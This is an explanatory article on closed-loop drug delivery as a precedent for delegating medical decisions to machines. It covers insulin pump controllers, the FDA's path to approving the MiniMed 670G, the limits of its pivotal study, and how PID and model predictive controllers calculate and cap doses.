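# Closed-loop drug delivery as a precedent for delegating medical decisions to machines

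## What is closed-loop drug delivery?

In closed-loop drug delivery, a device measures the patient, calculates a dose from the measurement, delivers it without human approval, and measures again. The loop is "closed" because each dose's effect on the patient feeds into the next calculation. The best-known examples are the insulin systems that people with diabetes wear at home. US regulators approved the first of these, the MiniMed 670G, on September 28, 2016, according to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*. Researchers and manufacturers have also built loops for hospital use that control anesthesia, sedation, intravenous fluids and the drugs that maintain blood pressure.

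Many medical machines contain a feedback loop that falls outside this definition. For example, a ventilator may keep the oxygen in its own gas mixture at the level a clinician chose. This loop makes no treatment decision because it regulates only the machine, whereas a loop that regulates something in the patient's body does make one. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* calls the second kind "physiological" to distinguish it from device-internal loops.

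### The parts of a loop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, lists three parts in its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023): a sensor, a control algorithm, and an actuator that delivers the treatment. For drugs, the actuator is usually a pump. The control algorithm, or controller, is the software that turns measurements into doses. The patient's body, the only part that isn't engineered, completes the loop.

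In an insulin system, the sensor is a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a probe worn under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes. The controller uses the latest reading and how fast glucose is rising or falling to predict the level, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead. It compares the prediction with a target, which is between 87 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) depending on the system. The pump then raises or lowers its steady flow of insulin, or adds a small extra dose. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* gives five minutes as the common interval between adjustments, which comes to 288 a day.

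The sensor often measures a proxy for the quantity of interest. A CGM reads glucose in the fluid between cells, because a probe there is safer than one in a vein. An anesthesia loop uses brain waves as a proxy for unconsciousness, and other drugs, movement or the surgeon's electrical cutting tools can distort the signal. If the reading is wrong, a controller that works as designed will still give the wrong dose. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) describes one example. When a sleeping patient rolls onto the sensor, the pressure lowers the reading and the controller cuts the insulin. When the patient rolls off, the reading rises sharply, which can look like the effect of a meal and lead the controller to give too much insulin.

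### Diabetes and insulin

Insulin is a hormone that helps glucose move from the blood into the body's cells, which use it for energy. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreas cells that make insulin, so people with the disease have to take it (US government health page: NIDDK, *Type 1 Diabetes*). They need both basal insulin, which is a steady background supply, and boluses, which are single larger doses for meals or to bring down a high glucose reading. Basal insulin generally makes up as much as half of the daily total (McGill, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026, *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes*).

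People usually calculate a meal bolus by counting the grams of carbohydrate in the meal and dividing by a personal ratio. Someone who needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams would take six units for a 60-gram lunch, plus or minus an adjustment for current glucose. An ordinary insulin pump delivers a programmed basal rate, but its owner must calculate and start every bolus.

Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low glucose. The brain runs largely on glucose, so within hours of a wrong dose a severe low can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and occasionally death. Clinicians count anything below 70 mg/dL as low and anything below 54 as more serious. McGill and colleagues call severe episodes rare but cite a rate of 36 to 41 per 100 patient-years in type 1 diabetes, or about one per person every two and a half years, which is often enough to make people afraid of insulin.

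Without enough insulin, the body burns fat for energy and produces ketones, and a build-up of ketones (ketoacidosis) can lead to coma or death, according to YourCareEverywhere's patient guide *Type 1 Diabetes*. Too little insulin also raises glucose, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) cites a randomized trial that compared intensive with standard treatment. A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, averaged about 7% in the intensive group and about 9% in the standard group. The intensive group had 50–76% less development and progression of eye, kidney and nerve disease.

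Continuous sensors have added a second measure, time in range, which is the share of time that glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The committee's goal for most adults is more than 70%, with less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. That allows about seven hours a day out of range, with less than one of them below 70 mg/dL. A stricter measure, time in tight range, uses 70 to 140 mg/dL, and people without diabetes spend a median of 96% of their time there. Both measures average over the whole day, so someone can score well despite spending an hour out of range after every dinner.

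### Slow insulin, fast meals

In a person without diabetes, glucose peaks about 30 minutes after a meal and rarely passes 140 mg/dL. A pump can't match that because it puts insulin under the skin, and the insulin takes time to reach the blood. McGill and colleagues report that rapid-acting insulin can take up to 30 minutes to have a measurable effect and often stays in the body for up to five hours. Bequette and colleagues put its peak effect at around 75 minutes. They also estimate that the sensor trails blood glucose by 5 to 10 minutes, and that filtering and other processing add another 5 to 10.

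Suppose someone eats lunch at noon without entering the meal into the controller. Blood glucose starts to rise at, say, 12:10, and the sensor shows the rise at about 12:25. Insulin given then has its greatest effect at about 13:40, so the readings may keep rising for more than an hour even though the right dose is already in the body. A controller that ignored this delay would respond to each high reading with more insulin, and much of that insulin would still be working in the late afternoon, long after the lunch had been absorbed. Controllers therefore keep a running estimate of insulin on board, meaning insulin already given that has not finished acting.

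The controller also cannot remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. It can only withhold further insulin, which does little to offset a large overdose. In Bequette and colleagues' example, a typical basal rate is 1 unit an hour, while a large meal may call for 15 units within a single five-minute interval, 180 times the basal amount for that interval. If the 15 units turn out to be a mistake, shutting off the pump for an hour offsets only one of them.

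So an overdose can put someone in danger the same afternoon, while an underdose usually means a few hours of high glucose. Designers have mostly responded by making their systems cautious, according to *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*. Faster insulins help somewhat. In one study cited in *Coming of age*, a 2016 review, a newer formulation appeared in the blood after about 5 minutes instead of 11, though its effect peaks much later. The same review links the delays to trial results showing larger benefits overnight, when nobody is eating or exercising, than during the day.

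The other remedy is to ask the user, who knows a meal is coming before a glucose sensor can detect it and can take a bolus 15 to 20 minutes before eating. Telling the system about an upcoming meal, with or without a carbohydrate count, is called a meal announcement. Nearly all automated insulin delivery (AID) systems today are hybrid closed loops, which depend on the user to announce meals or give meal doses. A fully closed loop needs no announcement, but it has to detect each meal first, normally from the rise in glucose, so it starts dosing for the meal late.

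### Anesthesia and intensive care

Hospital loops mostly deliver drugs straight into a vein and work over minutes or seconds rather than hours. In anesthesia, the clinician sets a target for the drug's effect, and the controller repeatedly compares the measured effect with the target and adjusts the infusion. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, a 2015 review, describes two kinds of loop, one for drugs that relax the muscles and one for drugs that keep the patient unconscious. The second kind relies on brain-wave measures such as the bispectral index (BIS), which rates the depth of anesthesia from 0 to 100. The patient may wake during surgery if the dose is too small. Too large a dose can lower blood pressure, and a sedated patient without a breathing machine may stop breathing, which leaves only minutes to act.

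In intensive care, closed-loop systems most often control blood pressure, using vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which narrow the blood vessels. Low pressure starves organs of blood, and longer periods of it are associated with more organ injury and more deaths. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a drop. They also cite observational data in which patients on norepinephrine were outside their target range about half the time, so a machine would not have to perform very well to improve on current care.

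The same review puts the delay of the whole loop at 2 to 4 minutes when an arm cuff measures blood pressure and at 10 to 30 seconds when a sensor in an artery does. The shorter figure probably describes the first sign of an effect, since the review also reports that norepinephrine takes 3 to 5 minutes to act after a change of rate. Even so, an excessive dose is far easier to correct with norepinephrine than with insulin, because someone can turn the pump down and the excess fades within minutes.

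### From fixed infusion to delegated authority

When a patient's blood pressure starts to drop during surgery, a fixed infusion continues at the set rate until a clinician changes it. An advisory device proposes a new rate on a screen, and the clinician decides whether to use it. Some designs also make the change once the clinician confirms it. Felippe and colleagues point out that confirmation removes some risks of automation but can bring back the reaction delay and the workload that the loop was supposed to remove.

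A device that doses under supervision changes the pump's rate on its own while an anesthesiologist watches from the room and can stop it. In the last arrangement, a device doses alone within limits. An example is an insulin system at three in the morning, when the user is asleep and no clinician is watching. Most of the supervision then has to come from alarms and from dosing limits, which are fixed rules that cap, delay or stop what the controller may deliver.

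At night, a closed-loop insulin system at home replaces a pump running at a fixed rate, not an expert. That helps explain why so much is delegated to it, even though home insulin is in some ways an unlikely place for delegation because the drug acts slowly, a dose can't be undone and no expert is nearby.

How much authority the machine has depends on which doses it may give without approval and who can overrule it. In a typical hybrid system, the controller may vary the basal rate and give correction doses for high readings. The user remains responsible for the meal dose and can switch the automation off or, on many systems, change the glucose target. Overruling the controller can prevent further doses but can't undo one already given.

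When the user and the controller share authority over dosing, they can together deliver too much insulin. If a user forgets the lunchtime bolus, the controller detects the rise in glucose and increases the insulin by itself. If the user then takes the full bolus late, the two doses stack and glucose can fall too far. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* adds that the bolus calculator may leave out the insulin that the loop has already delivered, so even the dose it recommends can cause a low. The paper advises reducing the late dose or skipping it.

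### When the loop stops

Fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault, such as a detached sensor or a dropped radio link, and stops automatic control. In the FDA's example, a sensor disconnects, and the device alerts the user and switches to delivering the drug at a preset rate. Fallback is thus often a return to the fixed infusion. Stopping the drug entirely can be worse, since a patient on a vasopressor may lose blood pressure within minutes and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin will eventually develop ketoacidosis. Continuing to dose from the last known reading is also risky. Felippe and colleagues accept it for very short gaps in the readings but call it hazardous for long ones.

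A fallback only works if someone can take over the task. The FDA recommends that the device show how much drug it has given and why it changed modes, and that designers allow for the time a person needs to react. The device should sometimes hand over control even when every part is working. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* argues that a system giving intravenous fluids should call the clinician when the patient fails to respond as expected, much as an autopilot hands control back to the pilot. The controller may not be able to distinguish a patient who is bleeding internally from one who just needs more fluid.

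### Three routes to market

In the United States, how much evidence a maker must produce depends on the route its device takes through the FDA, which sorts devices into three classes by risk. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out the main routes:

- Premarket approval, the most stringent, is for the highest-risk class and requires valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.
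- De Novo classification is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no legally marketed predecessor.
- A 510(k) clearance requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

When the FDA places a new type of device in the moderate-risk class, it can attach special controls, which are requirements that every later device of that type must also meet. Once the FDA has classified the first device of a type through the De Novo route, other manufacturers can generally use the lighter 510(k) route for theirs, according to the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021).

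## How did automated insulin dosing win its first approval?

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G reached the US market through premarket approval, the most demanding route, but the FDA had already accepted earlier steps toward automated dosing. Over the previous eight years, it had let researchers test a controller on people after trying it only in computer simulations, and had then approved a pump that could stop insulin by itself. The 670G could also increase insulin by itself, though only the basal supply.

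### Simulated patients

The Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation (JDRF), a charity, backed much of the early research. It launched an Artificial Pancreas Project in 2006 and funded a group of university centers. Researchers normally had to test a new controller on animals before they could test it on people. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues built a substitute for animal trials at the universities of Virginia and Padova, using 300 simulated people with type 1 diabetes (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children; *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, 2009).

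Each simulated person is a set of values for the 26 adjustable parameters of a mathematical model of how food passes through the stomach and gut, how much glucose the liver makes and how strongly insulin acts. The controller under test gets readings from a simulated sensor, with delays and errors, and sends doses to a simulated pump. A full day takes under two seconds to run, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so researchers can quickly test extreme situations that would be dangerous for a person.

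In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop controllers. In April it allowed a human trial based solely on simulated results. The University of Virginia said this cut several years of research to six months. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that 300 varied simulated patients would reflect the differences between people better than a small group of animals. A simulator can rule out a bad controller but can't show that one is safe, because, as they also warned, a controller that does well in simulation may not do well in a patient.

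The simulator underestimated the main danger of insulin, which is low glucose. Patients in closed-loop trials had low glucose far more often than simulated patients did, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces*. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) give some of the reasons in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. The developers had derived the first simulated patients from data on adults without diabetes, the best they had at the time. Their equations also left out the fact that insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level. They corrected this in a 2013 version, by which time 32 academic groups had used the original.

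Human trials had exposed the problem, and they remain the standard. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes simulated trials as a complement to conventional ones, and notes that the simulations leave out factors such as missed doses and dosing errors. That is a large omission for systems that rely on users to dose for meals.

Medtronic tested an early version of the 670G's controller in dogs before moving to people, rather than relying on the simulator as a shortcut. The simulator sped up other work in the field more than it helped the first approved device.

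### The JDRF roadmap

In 2009 the JDRF's project gained a roadmap that divided the path to an artificial pancreas into six steps. *New technologies for diabetes* lists them:

1. The pump stops insulin for a set time if the user does not answer a low-glucose alarm.
2. The pump cuts insulin when it predicts a low.
3. The pump also raises insulin when it predicts a high.
4. The system controls glucose continuously, but the user still gives meal doses (a hybrid closed loop).
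5. The system does everything, using insulin alone.
6. The system does everything, using insulin and at least one other hormone.

Under this plan, a machine would first get permission to withhold insulin, then to add some, and only later to handle meals, which call for the largest doses. The JDRF also used the steps as its funding plan, according to the conference abstract *Artifical Pancreas*. The Gray Sheet's *Artificial Pancreas Support Grows, But 2011 Target Date May Be Optimistic* reported that the charity wanted a product on sale as early as 2011, but some people at a public workshop expected it to take several years longer. American patients did wait longer, getting the first step in 2013 and the fourth in 2017, the year after the FDA approved it.

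### Pumps that stop insulin at a low reading

Medtronic's Veo pump, the first product to carry out step one, won European approval in 2009, according to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*. Its American counterpart, the MiniMed 530G, went on sale in September 2013. Innolitics' *MINIMED 530G INSULIN PUMP*, an online copy of the FDA's safety summary, gives the rules for the pump's Threshold Suspend feature.

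The user chose a glucose threshold between 60 and 90 mg/dL and could turn the feature off. Every five minutes the pump compared the sensor reading with the threshold. If the reading was too low, a siren sounded and the user could accept or cancel the suspension of insulin. If the user did neither, the pump stopped insulin for two hours and then resumed at the programmed rate.

After an unanswered alarm, the pump could not suspend insulin again for four hours, even if the readings stayed low. If the user had accepted the suspension, the pump could suspend again after as little as five minutes. The limit was therefore stricter when nobody was responding. The FDA was concerned that false low readings could make the pump withhold insulin repeatedly from someone whose glucose was already high, eventually causing ketoacidosis. It judged that a single mistaken two-hour suspension was unlikely to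 do serious harm. Someone with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour would miss two units.

The FDA kept the feature's official purpose narrow. The pump was meant to act when the user could not respond to the alarm, and users were not to rely on it to prevent or treat low blood sugar.

Medtronic tested the feature at home in a randomized trial called ASPIRE. The three-month trial assigned 121 people to a pump with Threshold Suspend and 126 to a pump without it. It met both of its main goals, showing that A1C did not get worse and that nighttime lows became smaller when measured by depth and duration together.

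The FDA concluded that the results did not show that the feature reduced nighttime hypoglycemia, because a low sensor reading is not the same as a clinical diagnosis. They also did not show that it left overall glucose control unharmed, because people using it tended toward higher glucose and had ketones more often. The trial had admitted only people who had at least two nighttime lows during a trial run, so the results might not apply to everyone. The agency still approved the device for home use, with these reservations on record. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* later reported a significant reduction in hypoglycemia with both simple and predictive suspension.

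The FDA classified the 530G as an "Artificial Pancreas Device System, Threshold Suspend". Caffrey (2016), in *FDA Approves Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, 1st Hybrid Closed Loop System*, recalls that people with type 1 diabetes mocked the term because the pump could do no more than switch itself off.

### Pumps that stop before the low

A pump that waits for a low glucose reading before it stops delivering insulin acts late, because insulin already under the skin keeps working. The second step was to let the pump stop delivery based on a glucose forecast. Medtronic's 640G, available in Europe from January 2015, was the first commercial pump to do this.

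In the United States, Medtronic introduced its predictive feature as part of the 670G. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2016) for the 630G, which the agency had approved seven weeks earlier, shows that the older pump stopped insulin only once glucose was already low. In the 670G, "Suspend before Low" stopped insulin if the pump predicted that glucose would come within 20 mg/dL of the user's low limit in about 30 minutes. With a limit of 70 mg/dL, it would stop insulin at a forecast of 90. The pump could therefore withhold insulin from someone whose glucose was normal at that moment and might have stayed normal.

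As before, the pump suspended insulin delivery for up to two hours if the user did not answer an alarm, though it could resume after 30 minutes if glucose recovered. This rule applied only in Manual Mode, in which the 670G worked as an ordinary pump with optional suspension. The suspend features were unavailable in Auto Mode, the new closed loop, because the controller could cut basal insulin to zero without sounding an alarm or waiting for a reply.

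### What the 670G could decide

According to the FDA's safety summary for the 670G, which Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System* reproduces, a new user had to run the pump in Manual Mode for 48 hours before switching on Auto Mode. The user also had to enter a carbohydrate ratio and a fingerstick reading no more than 12 minutes old.

The controller raised, lowered or stopped basal insulin based on sensor readings that arrived every five minutes. It aimed for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. The user could temporarily raise the target to 150, for example during exercise, but could not set it below 120. The 120 target is fairly cautious because it is 50 mg/dL above the threshold for low blood sugar.

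The controller could not give a bolus on its own. When a fingerstick reading was above 150 mg/dL, it calculated whether a correction dose was needed and, if so, proposed one for the user to accept or decline. Users had to handle all meal doses themselves, and the FDA warned that skipping one could leave glucose very high after eating.

The effect of a user's silence therefore depended on whether the change would raise or lower the dose. If a user in Manual Mode slept through a low alarm, the pump withheld insulin. If a user in Auto Mode ignored a proposed correction, the pump didn't deliver it. Both defaults led to less insulin, which is the safer error in the short run. Medtronic later let the controller deliver corrections on its own in the 780G, which the FDA approved in April 2023, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System*.

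### When Auto Mode gave up

The 670G had a halfway stage between automatic control and none, called Safe Basal, in which the pump delivered a steady rate and stopped responding to the sensor. Three kinds of trouble could trigger it:

- The system detected that the user was getting too much or too little basal insulin.
- The sensor seemed faulty, or disagreed with a fingerstick reading.
- No sensor reading had arrived for more than five minutes.

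The first trigger limited how long the controller could keep raising insulin or holding it back. A prolonged need to do either might be caused by something the controller could not detect, such as a bad sensor or a blocked tube. The pump then prompted the user to investigate, often with a fingerstick. If the user had not fixed the problem within 90 minutes, the pump returned from Auto Mode to Manual Mode.

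This fallback was reasonable, but it put the burden on the user, who might have to wake at night to prick a finger. Such demands later led many people to stop using Auto Mode. Safe Basal could also deliver the wrong dose. In the pivotal study, one participant developed severe high glucose because the steady rate was too low. The FDA required no change, reasoning that the feature had worked as designed.

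The FDA barred the 670G for children under seven and for anyone who used less than 8 units of insulin a day, because the system needed at least that much to operate safely. Someone on 8 units a day might get about four as basal insulin, or one unit every six hours, so a dosing error that an adult would hardly notice could be serious for them. In its approval order, the FDA (2016) required Medtronic to print this warning in the manual and all advertising.

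The FDA later lowered the age limit. In June 2018, after Medtronic had tested the unchanged device in children aged 7 to 13, the agency approved it for that age group, as the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2018) records. In August 2020 it approved the 770G, which used the same controller, for children aged two and older, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 770G System*.

### A sensor good enough for the machine but not for the user

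The FDA told users not to base any treatment decision on the 670G's sensor, and to check their blood glucose with a fingerstick meter before taking a correction dose. Yet the controller used the same sensor to adjust basal insulin day and night.

The sensor's readings differed from blood measurements by an average of 9.64% when users calibrated it three or four times a day. An error of that size matters much less when it is spread over many small decisions. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump delivers about 0.08 units in five minutes, and the controller can change course at the next reading, whereas a person acting on one bad reading might take several units at once.

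The argument works for random errors, which partly cancel out, but not for a sensor that reads too high for hours. The controller would then keep giving too much insulin, and the low-glucose alarm would also fail because it depended on the same sensor. The FDA's summary named this combination as a possible cause of severe hypoglycemia. The main independent check was the fingerstick reading used to calibrate the sensor. The system required at least two calibrations a day, and Medtronic recommended four.

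### The pivotal study

Between June 2015 and March 2016, Medtronic tested the 670G on people aged 14 to 75 at ten centers, and 123 of them completed the home study. All had used an insulin pump for more than six months. They spent a two-week run-in with the automation off, then three months at home with Auto Mode available. All but one also spent about six days in a hotel, where staff had them exercise for at least four hours a day, let them eat whatever they liked and drew blood day and night to measure their glucose.

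| Measure | Before or during run-in | Study period |
|---|---|---|
| A1C | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Time at or below 70 mg/dL | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Average sensor glucose | 150.2 mg/dL | 150.8 mg/dL |

No participant had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. Time in the target glucose range rose by about 80 minutes a day, and time with low blood sugar fell by 44%. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports a larger gain in time in range for adolescents (6.8 percentage points) than for adults (5.0).

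These are good results, but the study had no control group. Every participant used the automation second, so any benefit from practice, extra attention or being in a study would look like a benefit of the controller. Medtronic also designed the study to be purely descriptive, not to test a hypothesis.

Much of the improvement in A1C may have come from the training, the sensor and the frequent fingersticks rather than from the controller. Average sensor glucose did not fall when participants turned the automation on. It was already about 150 mg/dL during the run-in, which by the usual conversion corresponds to an A1C of about 6.9%, roughly their final level. The starting A1C of 7.4% mostly reflects their glucose levels before they enrolled, because A1C reflects average glucose over months.

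The changes in time in range are stronger evidence, because they come from the same people using the same equipment with the automation off and on. The controller seems to have reduced both low and high glucose readings without changing the average. That is still valuable, and the drop in lows is probably the most important finding.

The absence of severe lows is harder to interpret. Three months for 123 people adds up to about 31 patient-years. At the general rate that McGill and colleagues cite, one would expect 11 or 12 severe episodes in that time, so zero is encouraging. But Medtronic had excluded anyone with two or more recent episodes involving a coma, a seizure or medical help. It also required every participant to have a companion in the building overnight, and had them upload their data daily for the first two weeks of Auto Mode. Even without these caveats, zero episodes in 31 patient-years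 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per 100 patient-years, and a study of this size could not have detected a rare but deadly fault.

The study did find some common problems. Participants had 24 episodes of severe high glucose, seven of them in the run-in period. Of the 17 in the study period, six came from problems with infusion sets (the tubing that carries insulin into the body) and five from a fault that drained the pump's backup battery. Medtronic fixed that fault in the software it finally sold. The FDA announced that the study had produced no serious adverse events, but its own safety summary lists four, none of which looks like a dosing error: appendicitis, an infected wrist joint, a bowel infection and worsening arthritis.

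The FDA's 2012 guidance had recommended a stronger study, a randomized trial against a pump and sensor without automation. Shankara, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*, attribute the departure to Medtronic's two earlier, simpler devices, which were suspend-only. The agency had some reason to be flexible, since it already knew much of the hardware. Still, it was odd that Medtronic ran a randomized trial of 247 people for a pump that could only stop insulin, but an uncontrolled study half that size for one that could also increase it.

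### Approval with conditions

The review took only 104 days. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2016) record, the agency received the application on June 16, 2016, and approved it on September 28 without convening an outside panel.

In return, the FDA's approval order required Medtronic to run a year-long controlled clinical study after approval to confirm the device's safety, and to submit a plan for the study within 30 days. The FDA approved that plan in December 2016, according to beudamed's *P160017 S004*, a copy of the agency's records. Medtronic had to send progress reports every six months for the first two years, and the FDA could withdraw the approval if the company failed to comply.

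The order also required Medtronic to report within 30 days any death or serious injury that the device might have caused, and any malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. Each year the company had to tell the FDA how many devices it had distributed, which the agency needed to know to work out how often these events happened. Medtronic also had to file with the FDA before making any change that affected the device's safety or effectiveness, including a change to the controller's software.

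## How does an insulin controller choose a dose, and what stops it giving too much?

An insulin controller uses the latest glucose reading and a record of past doses to send the pump a new instruction every five minutes. Some controllers respond to the gap between glucose and its target, some forecast glucose and choose the doses with the best predicted result, and others follow rules modeled on a clinician's judgment. Designers add dosing limits to every method because any of these calculations can be wrong and nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it.

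### Reacting to the gap

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, long a standard method in chemical plants, sets the insulin rate by adding three terms:

$$u_k = K_P\,e_k + K_I \sum_{i=0}^{k} e_i + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

Here $u_k$ is the insulin rate at step $k$, and the error $e_k$ is the glucose reading minus the target. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are fixed numbers that set how strongly the controller responds to the current error, the sum of all errors so far and the change since the last reading, respectively.

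Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL, $K_P$ is 0.02 and $K_D$ is 0.1. At a reading of 180, the first term is 1.2 units an hour. If glucose has risen by 10 since the last reading, the third term adds 1 unit an hour, and if it has fallen by 10, the third term subtracts 1. The middle term corrects errors that persist. If glucose settles at 140, the sum of the errors keeps growing and slowly raises the rate. After a big meal, though, the sum may be so large that it still adds insulin when glucose is back at the target.

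None of the three terms counts insulin already given. Designers therefore added insulin feedback, which lowers the rate when the estimated amount of insulin in the blood is high. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* uses a version that simplifies to:

$$u'_k = (1+\gamma)\,u_k - \gamma\,I_k$$

$u'_k$ is the corrected rate, $\gamma$ is the strength of the feedback, here 0.5, and $I_k$ is the estimated insulin in the blood, scaled to match the delivery rate when that rate is steady. If the PID rate is 2 units an hour and $I_k$ is also 2, the corrected rate stays at 2. If $I_k$ is only 1, because glucose has just started to rise, the corrected rate goes up to 2.5. If $I_k$ is 5 after a meal, it drops to 0.5. The feedback moves insulin earlier without changing the rate the controller eventually settles on.

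In a hospital study, *The effect of insulin feedback on closed loop glucose control* (2011), eight adults spent about 30 hours on a PID controller with insulin feedback. The estimated insulin levels tracked the measured ones well (a correlation of 0.86), and glucose averaged 132 mg/dL two hours after breakfast. But three of the eight needed extra carbohydrate after that meal.

### Forecasting and searching

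Model predictive control (MPC) starts from a mathematical model of how insulin and food change the user's glucose. At each step the controller does the following:

1. It forecasts glucose under different plans for the coming doses.
2. It gives each plan a cost, which is higher the further the forecast strays from the target.
3. It picks the cheapest plan that breaks none of the dosing limits.
4. It delivers only the first dose of that plan, then solves the whole problem again when the next reading arrives.

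A textbook cost function looks like this:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat g_{k+i} - r)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} (u_{k+i} - u_b)^2, \qquad 0 \le u_{k+i} \le u_{\max}$$

$J$ is the quantity the controller minimizes, $\hat g_{k+i}$ is the glucose forecast for $i$ steps ahead, $r$ is the target, $u_{k+i}$ is a planned dose and $u_b$ is the usual basal dose. $N$ is the number of steps in the forecast and $M$ is the number of doses in the plan. With five-minute steps, an $N$ of 12 covers one hour. A larger weight $\lambda$ keeps the planned doses closer to $u_b$, and $u_{\max}$ is the largest dose the controller may plan. Because the controller solves the problem again every few minutes, a bad forecast affects only one small dose before a new reading can correct it.

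With a target of 120, this cost function penalizes a forecast of 70 as much as a forecast of 170, although the first is far more dangerous. Bequette and colleagues replaced the squared error with a risk score that penalizes low glucose more heavily. Their controller also estimates how uncertain each forecast is, especially around meals, and chooses doses that keep the probability of low glucose small.

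*Diabetes Technology* gives two reasons why researchers came to prefer MPC: it can allow for the delays in the sensor and the insulin, whereas PID only reacts, and it is easier to fit to a particular patient. In a trial described in *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system*, Pinsker and colleagues found that MPC also performed better than PID, keeping glucose in range nearly 75% of the time even with an unannounced meal. Steil, whose group first described PID control for insulin, objected that the result could not be extended to every PID algorithm. His objection is fair, because such a trial compares particular gains and models as much as it compares the two methods.

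### Rules, and what is on the market

Fuzzy logic controllers use rules that imitate an experienced clinician, such as "if glucose is high and rising fast, give much more insulin." They are called fuzzy because their categories overlap. A reading of 170 may count as partly normal and partly high, and the controller blends the doses from the two rules so that the dose doesn't jump when glucose crosses a threshold. Researchers piloted the best-known version, MD-Logic, in 2010.

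All three methods are in commercial use, according to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*, though manufacturers keep the details proprietary. *Automated hybrid closed loop control with a proportional integral derivative based system* reports that Medtronic's early hybrid closed loop used PID with insulin feedback. The company later modified its algorithm for the 780G. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* classifies Control-IQ, the controller in Tandem's pumps, as MPC. The table draws on a comparison of US systems by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators.

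| System | What the controller responds to | Baseline for the basal rate | Automatic correction doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Recent glucose trends | Daily insulin use, updated every midnight | Up to every 5 minutes above 120 mg/dL |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi (Control-IQ) | 30-minute forecast | Rates the user programs | At most one an hour |
| Omnipod 5 | 60-minute forecast | Daily insulin use, updated at each pod change | None |
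| twiist | 6-hour forecast | Rates the user programs | None |
| iLet | Glucose trends and learned daily patterns | Body weight at first, then learned | Up to every 5 minutes above the target |

A system without automatic correction doses can still treat high glucose by raising the basal rate. The difference is mainly one of speed.

### Subtracting the insulin on board

A controller can most easily overdose someone by correcting the same high reading several times. Suppose glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL (the correction factor). The correction is (220 − 120) / 50, or 2 units. Fifteen minutes later the insulin has barely begun to act, glucose is still 220, and the same calculation gives another 2 units. After another 15 minutes it gives 2 more. The user has now received 6 units, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL, which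 is more than the 220 they started with.

To prevent this, the controller subtracts the insulin on board (IOB) from each new dose:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{g - r}{CF} - \text{IOB}, \qquad \text{IOB} = \sum_j u_j\,\frac{D - t_j}{D}$$

In this formula $g$ is current glucose, $r$ is the target and $CF$ is the correction factor. Each earlier dose $u_j$, given $t_j$ minutes ago, counts for less as time passes and for nothing after $D$ minutes. If the answer is negative, the controller gives no correction. *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) uses this straight-line decay with a $D$ of six hours. Applied to the example, with glucose still reading 220 each time, it gives:

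| Time | Dose without subtraction | Insulin on board | Dose with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 2 units | 0 | 2 units |
| 15 minutes | 2 units | 1.92 units | 0.08 units |
| 30 minutes | 2 units | 1.91 units | 0.09 units |
| Total | 6 units | | 2.17 units |

$D$ is itself a safety setting. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) uses a curve from Loop, an open-source controller, in which insulin peaks at 55 minutes and is gone after four hours. Suppose the user took the first 2 units and is still at 220 two hours later. With the six-hour line, 1.33 units are treated as still active, so 0.67 more is allowed. With the four-hour curve, only about 0.48 units are treated as active, so 1.52 more is allowed, over twice as much. If the insulin lasts longer than the curve assumes, the uncounted insulin acts on top of the new dose.

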